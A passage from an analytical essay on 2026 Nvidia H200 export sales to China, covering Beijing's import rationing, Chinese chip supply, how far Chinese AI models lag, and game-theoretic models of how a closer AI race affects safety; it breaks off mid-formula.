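By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Other H200s had arrived in small quantities through intermediaries and indirect routes, but Beijing had still not approved imports on a large scale.

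| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Licensed by Washington by May 2026 (including some AMD chips) | About 880,000 |
| Authorized by Beijing for three companies in early 2026 | 400,000 |
| Possible total under Beijing's July policy | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
| Delivered to each of several large companies by November | About 10,000 |

In practice Beijing's limit was much tighter than Washington's. The chips in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as all the accelerators IFP expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. Mowshowitz had named a Chinese refusal as one of the few things that could keep the H200 decision from being terrible, and China did refuse most of the chips.

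The idle chips may still have left American companies with less compute. If Nvidia made all 600,000 while its suppliers' factories were full, then under the same assumptions as for a completed sale, American buyers would have lost about 570,000 H200-equivalents, or 4 percent of the compute IFP expected them to add in 2026. China would have gained almost nothing. The loss would be smaller if some of the chips came from spare stock, and temporary if Nvidia now sells them elsewhere.

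It isn't clear when Nvidia made these chips. IFP estimated that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by the time it paused production in March, while the *Financial Times* put the stock at about 500,000 in August. Either Nvidia resumed production or the estimates cover different things.

The refusal seems to have hurt Chinese companies. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Companies would be unlikely to pay that if they could get enough Huawei chips that did the same job. But the figure comes from one person and describes an unofficial market, where sellers also charge for legal risk, and part of the increase reflects the worldwide chip shortage.

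### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on October 25. At that rate, annual sales would be close to the $10 billion that Bloomberg Intelligence had expected if Beijing allowed the H200. Kress then said that "we are no longer shipping" these products to China, but did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne.

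If Nvidia charged roughly $30,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion in revenue would pay for about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number Washington had licensed. That assumed price is for the chip alone. A year before the price rise, an H200 server cost about 2 million yuan, or a little under $300,000, which works out to about $37,000 for each chip and its share of the server. Some of the 80,000 may be among the chips in Hong Kong, because Nvidia can record a sale before Beijing lets the buyer bring the chips in.

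Three later events could have restarted the trade, but by early December there was no sign that any of them had:

- Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports warm words between them, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.
- Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 23. On the same day Washington blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The state-backed *Global Times* warned readers not to take Huang's return as a sign of looser controls, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).
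- Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Senators pressed Huang about smuggling and Nvidia's compliance with the rules, and the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. The China specialist Scott Kennedy thinks the two sides may negotiate up to that deadline (quoted in Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). Chips could be part of an extension. But China's commerce ministry recently expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with Washington's new limits on renting chips, and Democrats who want tighter controls take over Congress in January.

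### Millions of orders for a weaker card

While the H200s waited in Hong Kong, Chinese companies were trying to buy a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX PRO 5500, a card that is designed for powerful desktop computers and meets the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of them by October 2026, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. At about $11,400 per card, their orders are worth more than $35 billion. Chinese customers in total had ordered more than six million cards.

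They will receive far fewer. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make no more than three million in 2027 for the whole world, and another said partners might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. For the three large companies, that would mean roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives a figure of about 1 percent of the six million for the first four months.

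The orders probably overstate demand, because companies that expect to receive only a fraction of what they order have a reason to ask for more than they need. But they show that big Chinese companies still wanted to build on Nvidia's hardware after officials had discouraged it for more than a year. That supports Huang's view that CUDA attracts companies to Nvidia's hardware.

The companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference, which Beijing wants Chinese chips to handle. An H200 used for training takes little business from Huawei if the laboratory would not have trained on Huawei's chips anyway. A card used to answer chatbot requests competes more directly, so sales of this weaker card might displace more Chinese chips per unit of compute than sales of the H200. Commercial deliveries begin in the first quarter of 2027, so Beijing still has time to restrict the card as it did the H20.

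### What Chinese factories can supply

Rationing imports was practical for Beijing only if Chinese chips could replace some of them. Estimates of China's chip production for 2026 vary widely. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s and IFP expected 630,000, while China Money Network put domestic supply at 3.5 million chips. The 3.5 million figure is consistent with the CNAS estimate if the average Chinese chip is 11 percent as fast as an H200, and with the IFP estimate if it is 18 percent as fast. Either speed would be about that of the H20, which Beijing had refused.

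Huawei accounts for most of the high-performance output. The two forecasts behind IFP's estimate equal about 310,000 and 800,000 Ascend 910C chips. The gap between them is larger than the number of H200s Beijing was prepared to approve, so a small error in estimating Huawei's output could hide any effect of the imports.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could get far more processors in 2025 than it had memory to finish. While that remained true, a higher yield at SMIC would have given Huawei more processors from the same silicon, but they would have had to wait for memory.

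How fast China's output grows will therefore depend largely on its ability to make HBM. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, aims for 30 percent of the DRAM market by 2030 and is adding a sixth very large factory, according to a Tom's Hardware headline. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, so a larger DRAM industry would give China more chips to stack. But stacking them reliably is difficult, so CXMT's target is weak evidence of how many accelerators China can finish in 2027.

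There is better evidence that Chinese chips can handle inference. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were already serving substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek gave no figure for that traffic. Still, serving paying users is a harder test than a demonstration, and other companies can use the code DeepSeek released.

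The division of work in Beijing's July policy makes sense on this evidence. A fault during inference may spoil a few answers, and the company can send the requests to another machine. But a fault during training can stop thousands of chips working together, and one of DeepSeek's training runs had already failed on Ascend chips. The policy's drawback is that inference often depends on memory bandwidth, and HBM is what China lacks most.

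James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues that the H200 arrived too late because Chinese-made chips already dominated the market there. But market share is a poor measure of whether the H200 came too late, because blocking imports raises the domestic share. Suppose Chinese factories and imports each supply 600,000 H200-equivalents, or half the market. If Beijing cuts imports to 200,000, the domestic share rises to 75 percent even though the factories make no more chips, and Chinese companies get a third less new compute.

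### What rationing does to the crowd-out ratio

The crowd-out ratio, $\kappa$, stays at zero until imports fill the gap between Chinese demand and what Chinese factories can make. A government that approves each purchase can keep imports within that gap. Beijing's July policy comes close to this by reserving inference for Chinese chips and allowing H200s for work those chips do badly.

China Money Network puts demand at just over 5 million chips and supply at 3.5 million, a gap of about 1.5 million. If the missing chips were only as fast as the average Chinese chip, roughly 170,000 to 270,000 H200s would fill that gap. The July policy would have allowed fewer than 200,000, so it would have displaced few or no Chinese chips. If all 880,000 chips that Washington licensed had been sold, they could have displaced many.

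That calculation probably understates the gap, because the demand figure is a minimum and companies that would pay three times the old price for an H200 server presumably want more than they can get. If the true gap were four times as large, even 880,000 H200s would displace few Chinese chips. Either way, a large $\kappa$ would require the Chinese government to keep allowing imports after the gap was filled, and it has done the opposite.

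The rule that Beijing considered in early 2026 could even make $\kappa$ negative. Suppose a company had to buy one Chinese chip, equal in compute, for every two H200s. If Chinese factories had spare capacity, each imported H200 would increase domestic output by half an H200-equivalent, and $\kappa$ would be −0.5. If the factories were already selling everything they could make, the rule would only change who got the chips, although a guaranteed market might persuade investors to fund another factory.

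By rationing H200s, Beijing protects Huawei's sales better than its ability to learn from customers, because the companies allowed to train on H200s are among Huawei's most useful testers. Selling the H200 could therefore keep China dependent on Nvidia for training, which is the strongest part of the dependence argument. But the chips would also help those companies train better models in the meantime, and Beijing can reduce its approvals whenever Huawei's Ascend chips become good enough.

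Chinese officials gave up a great deal of compute during a shortage, which suggests that they took the danger to domestic chipmakers seriously. Supporters of sales could say this shows that Beijing agrees with them that imports would harm Huawei. But by limiting imports, Beijing prevents that harm.

Imports have so far been too small for anyone to measure $\kappa$ directly. If 80,000 H200s had all reached China, they would have added about 13 percent to the compute that IFP expected Chinese factories to supply in 2026. Forecasts of Huawei's output differ by a factor of more than two, so nobody could reliably isolate the effect of those chips on it.

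### Whether earlier bans caused the caution

Supporters of sales can reasonably reply that Beijing refused the chips after Washington had spent three years restricting them, so it may have been reacting to a seller that had become unreliable. A country that had never faced a ban might have kept buying.

The history of the H20 supports this. Chinese companies built AI systems around the chip while they could get it, and the government campaigned publicly against it after the April 2025 halt in sales. The Emerging Technology Observatory says Chinese hesitation over the H200 reflects that experience. By Huang's account, Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, so Beijing had once tolerated heavy dependence.

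Chinese chips were also much better in 2025 than in 2022, which made it easier to refuse foreign ones. AI had become more important, which made relying on a rival for it more dangerous. And Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry since long before the first AI chip controls, so it might eventually have started protecting that industry even without US restrictions. The bans probably made China refuse the chips sooner, but we can't tell how much sooner from two years of Chinese policy.

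For a decision about new sales, the reason for Beijing's refusal matters less than whether Washington can change it. If Beijing refused out of distrust, a steady supply over several years might persuade it to relax, and $\kappa$ might then rise. That won't happen if Washington can revoke licences at any time or Nvidia stops shipping without explanation. Washington would also have to supply a lot of compute before Beijing trusted it.

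## How far extra compute closes the gap in AI models

Too few H200s have reached China for anyone to see their effect on Chinese models, so any estimate has to start from how developers use chips and how far Chinese models trail with the compute they already have.

### What developers use chips for

In a final training run, a company trains the model it plans to release. The work is mostly arithmetic, and thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. H200s are a fairly close substitute for B300s in this work if developers train with 8-bit numbers. Their main weakness is networking, because a buyer has to link more than twice as many H200s as B300s.

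Before a final run, researchers test their ideas in smaller experiments. Most of these need relatively few chips, and a company can run them in separate buildings, so H200s are nearly as good as newer chips that supply the same total computing power, except for testing methods designed for newer hardware. Parrack expects the use of chips for research to grow, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on as well as for their experiments.

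In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. A B300 has 2.3 times the H200's 8-bit speed but only 1.7 times its bandwidth, so the H200 is at less of a disadvantage here than in a final training run. Because no customer is waiting for an answer, a company can process many attempts together on slower chips. This works less well for very long tasks, because the next round of training may have to wait for the slowest attempts.

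Older chips can also serve large modern models to users. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud H200s and newer B200s when it tested the model. But without large groups of closely linked chips, H200s are an expensive way to give many users fast answers from a very large model, so they are better suited to bulk jobs that can wait.

Serving users may also improve later models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, published in Interconnects, that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A company with too few chips to serve many users would collect less feedback.

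In all four uses, H200s also need more electricity than B300s for the same work, though mainland China has plenty of power.

### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. Its method treats models like students and test tasks like exam questions. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

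Here $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converts capability into a score on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times V4's. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

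DeepSeek's own results made V4 look only about two months behind, largely because of the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, V4 scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. *How far behind are open models?* also finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models, which anyone can download, trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions can end up in training data.

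Many measurements compare open models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. They are still useful because the best open models are Chinese, though they leave out any better Chinese models that are closed. The latest, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

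The gap is often wider in cybersecurity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open models trailing by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, was well below the newest leading models.

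The table adds two averages from Epoch AI and an April comparison from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), which uses a different index from Raschka's.

| Source | Comparison | Gap in months | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | – |
| Artificial Analysis | Best open models and GPT-5.5, April 2026 | – | 54 against 60 |
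| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, May 2026 | About 8 | 800 against 1,260 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, average from January to May 2026 | 4 | 8 points |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 | – |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models, December 2026 | 3 | 337 against 368 |

Even one organisation's figures can be hard to reconcile. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that rate, an eight-point gap would take about seven months to close, but the average lag Epoch reports is four months. The frontier may have moved faster than its trend in early 2026, and it advances in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the measured lag depends on whether a model is matched to the next leader above or below it, and prefers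 to compare smooth trend lines.

The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, the files needed to run it. Moonshot had planned that release for July 27. If no other open model passed K3 in the meantime, the gap reached about 195 days just before November 4. That day, Moonshot released the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind.

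A reasonable range for the American lead in released models is three to eight months. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimates the lead over K3 at no less than four months and most likely six.

### Why the compute gap is larger

With about nine times China's compute, the United States might seem likely to have a much longer lead. The historian of technology policy need not guess at the size of the mismatch, because a compute ratio can be turned into months. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year and the current ratio is $R$, the follower has as much compute as the leader had this many months ago:

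$$L = 12 \cdot \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

CNAS reports that American compute triples every year. At that rate, a ninefold American lead in compute puts China 24 months behind. If compute instead grows 4.2-fold a year, as frontier training runs do, the same lead amounts to about 18 months. Chinese models trail by much less than either estimate. 4o4-ai quotes Lambert as finding it "surprising" that closed models did not pull further ahead, given the difference in compute.

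Part of the explanation is that several competing American developers split the country's compute and use much of it to serve customers rather than to build better models. The national ratio also leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Diffusion probably explains more. One route is distillation, training a model on a more capable model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Its members have political reasons to stress this, but Mowshowitz also judges K3 "somewhat distilled". In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also count smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers as American contributions.

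Chinese developers can also learn from published work and from seeing what succeeds. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Moonshot built K3 by scaling up known methods, with far fewer resources than its American competitors. DeepSeek, by contrast, switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies did, with R1 in January 2025.

A formula from Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows why extra compute may then change little. Suppose a follower can match a capability by several independent routes, and route $j$ succeeds at a rate of $\lambda_j$ a month. The follower uses whichever works first, so its expected wait is

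$$\frac{1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If a company would take 24 months on average to catch up through its own research and 8 months by copying, the expected wait until one of them succeeds is 6 months. Doubling the speed of its own research cuts the wait only to 4.8 months, while blocking all copying raises it to 24. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two routes as independent. In practice they are not, because a company also needs chips to train on copied answers.

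American companies may also be further ahead than their public models show, because, as Raschka points out, they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company tests a model internally for three months longer than a Chinese company does, a three-month gap between their public releases means a real gap of six months.

### What a sale might do to the gap

The same conversion gives a rough idea of what H200 sales would do. Selling 880,000 spare chips during 2026 would have lowered the American advantage in total compute from about 8.7 times to 6.5. The table assumes a six-month model gap that shrinks in proportion to the compute gap.

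| Spare H200s sold | Reduction in the compute gap | Reduction in the model gap |
|---|---|---|
| 880,000 | 2.4 to 3.2 months | 0.8 months |
| 3 million | 6.3 to 8.2 months | 2.1 months |

Nobody has measured whether the gap in AI models shrinks in proportion to the gap in compute. The effect could be smaller if Chinese developers mostly copy, since more chips don't help them copy a model that no one has released. It could be larger if Beijing gave most of the chips to one or two strong laboratories. The benefit would take months to appear, because a company has to install the chips and train a model on them.

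### What Chinese developers say limits them

Reports from Chinese companies suggest that some would gain much more than this average. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). A company in that position would gain far more from buying H200s than one that already has a large stock of its own chips.

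Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation. The November limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. Both companies' accounts come from anonymous sources, and a developer that is behind schedule has a motive to blame the US government. Still, a missed release date is better evidence than a general complaint. Z.ai's case suggests that access to American models can matter as much as access to American chips.

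### Whether scarcity made Chinese AI more efficient

Critics of export controls often cite DeepSeek as proof that scarcity produces better engineering. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which have slower chip-to-chip connections than H100s. Its engineers wrote code that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them, which helped make up for the slower connections. They would have had much less reason to do this on H100s.

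Chip restrictions explain DeepSeek's other savings less well. DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and the model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Both techniques save money on any chip, so a company with plenty of H100s would want them too.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compression, more efficient inference and other ways to save compute, relative to American research. Around major US policy events, weekly copying of language-model code for further development rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese developers and 0.012 among Americans. These are associations, and they are hard to interpret because ChatGPT appeared nearly two months after the October 2022 controls. OpenAI did not offer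 it in China, which gave Chinese developers another reason to work on models they could run themselves.

Developers still face pressure to use less compute in 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, while GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion, was delayed. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. In Moonshot's experiments, a design later used in K3 matched a standard model while using 20 percent less training compute.

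But American companies have also become more efficient, without the same shortage. CAISI compared the cost of running V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Jin and colleagues also cite a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Every developer gains from savings like these, so China would probably have achieved most of its savings without the shortage, though some might have come later.

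Efficiency also makes extra chips more valuable. A company that cuts the compute needed for training by 20 percent can do 1.25 times as much training with the chips it has, so 10,000 more H200s add as much training as 12,500 would have before. If a sale doubled a company's compute, complacency would have to make it miss about three improvements of that size to cancel the gain. That seems unlikely, especially since researchers need chips to discover and test improvements.

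### Whether a stronger follower speeds up the frontier

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American by Epoch AI's measure, so better Chinese models move the frontier only by changing what American companies do. One way they could do this is through published methods. Jin and colleagues find that researchers at American companies regularly use or discuss Chinese open models in their papers. If one of those companies adopted a Chinese method that saved 20 percent of training compute, it could apply the saving to far more chips than the inventor has. But American companies may already have found similar methods and kept them private, and K3's reliance on known techniques suggests that a strong follower doesn't always produce many new methods for others to adopt.

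Competition may matter more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 upset the assumption in Washington and Silicon Valley that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 was also cheaper than the American models it competed with. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said American laboratories were "clearly worried", according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a major American laboratory returned to releasing open models within weeks, but does not attribute the decision to K3.

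A company worried about Chinese competition might release its next model sooner or spend more on training. But releasing a finished model earlier does little to speed up development. Cheap Chinese models could slow frontier progress by taking revenue that American companies would have spent on chips. American companies also compete with each other, so they would have strong reasons to hurry even if China were two years behind.

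No one has measured how much Chinese competition speeds up American progress. An H200 sale would have a smaller effect than Chinese competition as a whole, because it would probably shorten the American lead by a month or two at most unless the sale were very large. If chip factories were already at capacity, selling 880,000 H200s would also deprive American developers of about 6 percent of the compute they add in a year. Borrowing a single method as good as Moonshot's would more than make up for that loss, but Moonshot found its method without a large supply of H200s.

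## Whether a closer race leaves less room for safety

Selling China 880,000 H200s might shorten the American lead in AI models by a little under a month. To someone who mainly fears that AI will cause a catastrophe, the lost time matters only if a developer would have used it to make a model safer. Researchers have built several mathematical models of how competitors trade safety against speed, and in most of them a smaller lead means less caution. Few of them include chips, so applying them to a chip sale requires some interpretation.

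### Why a small lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

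A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can just beat it by choosing $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth $s - \Delta$ to the follower on average, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The follower holds back if

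$$s - \Delta \le s(1 - e) \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as $\Delta/e$. With a lead ($\Delta$) of 0.3 and enmity ($e$) of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If a chip sale cut the lead to 0.2, that chance would rise to 60 percent.

Enmity matters just as much as the lead in this formula. If the same sale also reduced the follower's enmity from a half to a third, safety would stay at 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations and sharing technology, and a supporter of chip sales could argue that the sales do both.

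Only the leader's lead over the second-placed team, $\Delta$, matters here. The company closest behind the best American laboratory is usually another American laboratory, so a sale that strengthens a Chinese company in third or fourth place might leave $\Delta$ unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but if enmity varies, a more hostile team can limit the leader's safety even from further behind. For example, an American follower 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.2 allows the leader safety of 0.5, while a Chinese follower 0.3 behind with enmity of 1 allows only 0.3.

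### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, and a 67 percent chance if both teams know both capabilities.

That result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck. If $k_i$ is a country's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning against country $j$ is

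$$\frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

In this formula, $e$ is the usual mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive a small advantage is. A country ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if $m$ is 1 and 98 percent of the time if $m$ is 20.

When countries learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut safety, or that they are close and cut it drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually larger, so knowing each other's capabilities lowers the risk compared with each country knowing only its own. In a very decisive race, it raises the risk.

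Overestimating a rival can lead people to rush despite safety concerns, as it did in the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's physicists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they hurried because they feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

Licensed chip sales have a small advantage over smuggling because Washington knows roughly how many licensed chips have gone to China, while estimates of smuggled chips are much less certain. But a sale also narrows the gap between the two countries, and a decisive race is most dangerous when they discover that they are close.

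### A chip sale as a subsidy

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closest to modelling a chip sale. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that spends $X_p$ on performance and $X_s$ on safety gets

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so odds of 4 mean an 80 percent chance. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well safety and performance respond to more compute. The most important parameter is $\theta$, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

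Suppose compute gets cheaper for two identical developers, and each doubles both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding a disaster would be multiplied by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, this multiplier is 1.19 if $\theta$ is 0.5 and 0.84 if $\theta$ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$ and safer if it is smaller.

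Selling H200s to China makes compute cheaper for one side only. In Jensen and colleagues' model, lowering one developer's price while keeping the other's fixed reduces safety at first, unless $\theta$ is low. This happens because the subsidized developer becomes a stronger competitor, and both developers put more of their effort into winning. If the subsidy keeps growing, safety eventually rises towards certainty, because the other developer can no longer compete and the subsidized one can put more effort into safety.

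Selling chips would lead to that safe outcome only if Washington gave China so much compute that American developers dropped out, which nobody in the debate wants. A sale of several hundred thousand H200s is much more like the small subsidy, so in this model it makes a disaster more likely unless better AI is also easy to make safe.

If one developer gets more performance than the other from the same compute and $\theta$ is fairly high, subsidizing the stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one catch up. If $\theta$ is higher still, it is best to subsidize neither. These comparisons assume that both developers pay the same price for compute before any subsidy, so they apply only loosely to the United States and China.

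Jensen and colleagues find that giving chips to the more careful developer reliably improves safety only when just the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer believes safety is far easier to achieve than the careful one does. When their beliefs differ only slightly, subsidizing the careful developer can reduce safety, because its competitor falls behind and cuts corners on safety, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. Believing that American laboratories are somewhat more careful than Chinese ones is therefore not enough to decide who should have the chips.

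Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove them. Nobody knows the value of $\theta$ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow, which suggests that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are similar. If so, the dividing line for an equal fall in prices would be a $\theta$ of about 1.

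### When a race sustains itself

In all these models, each competitor chooses once, but real developers can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge.

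In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ as it advances and shrink at a rate $\beta$ as its competitor advances. A single disaster rate, $\lambda$, represents the danger of racing. They compare a pattern in which both firms always race with one they call pacing. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and not too far ahead of safety hold back to let it catch up, then advance no faster than it does.

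| Disaster rate | Patterns that can sustain themselves |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$ below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing |
| $\lambda$ between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| $\lambda$ above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing |

In one of their examples, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. They set $\lambda$ at 0.9. Both firms would then do better by pacing, but each races because it expects the other to. If the competitor is going to race regardless, a leader that slows down until the competitor catches up earns slightly less than one that keeps racing (0.3396 against 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit).

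This model suggests that a closer race isn't always worse. When pacing works, the follower races until it catches up, and both firms keep to a safe speed only after that. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The model can't show the effect of giving one firm more chips, though, because both firms have the same top speed.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build a lead in the months before its competitor sees its progress and responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay before competitors see each other's progress is short enough. American laboratories create such a delay when they use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

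*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race or pause. In the model, the countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. With a larger gap, the leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. If both countries fear a catastrophe enough, both pause.

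By contrast, Tan (2026) finds in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not deter countries from racing. A catastrophe would hurt a country whether it or its rival caused it, so the harm counts equally against racing and waiting. Waiting offers no protection if the rival is going to deploy its AI anyway.

The disagreement is mostly about whether restraint changes what the rival does. Tan assumes the rival is already speeding up, while Fudenberg and Koh assume each side can see the other's progress and respond to it. For restraint to work between countries, each must be able to detect a breach and respond before it loses too much ground, and how much time it has to do so depends on compute.

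### How long a leader could stop

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leader could halt before its follower drew level, which is the catch-up time. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results. If $F$ is the leader's capability and $F_B$ the follower's, the follower advances at

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a_B\, e^{\gamma_B t}\, \frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta \max(F - F_B,\, 0)$$

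The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at a speed set by $a_B$, speeds up at a rate $\gamma_B$ as the follower gets more compute, and speeds up further as better AI helps with research, an effect represented by $\phi$. The second term is diffusion, which closes a share $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month and stops once the follower catches up.

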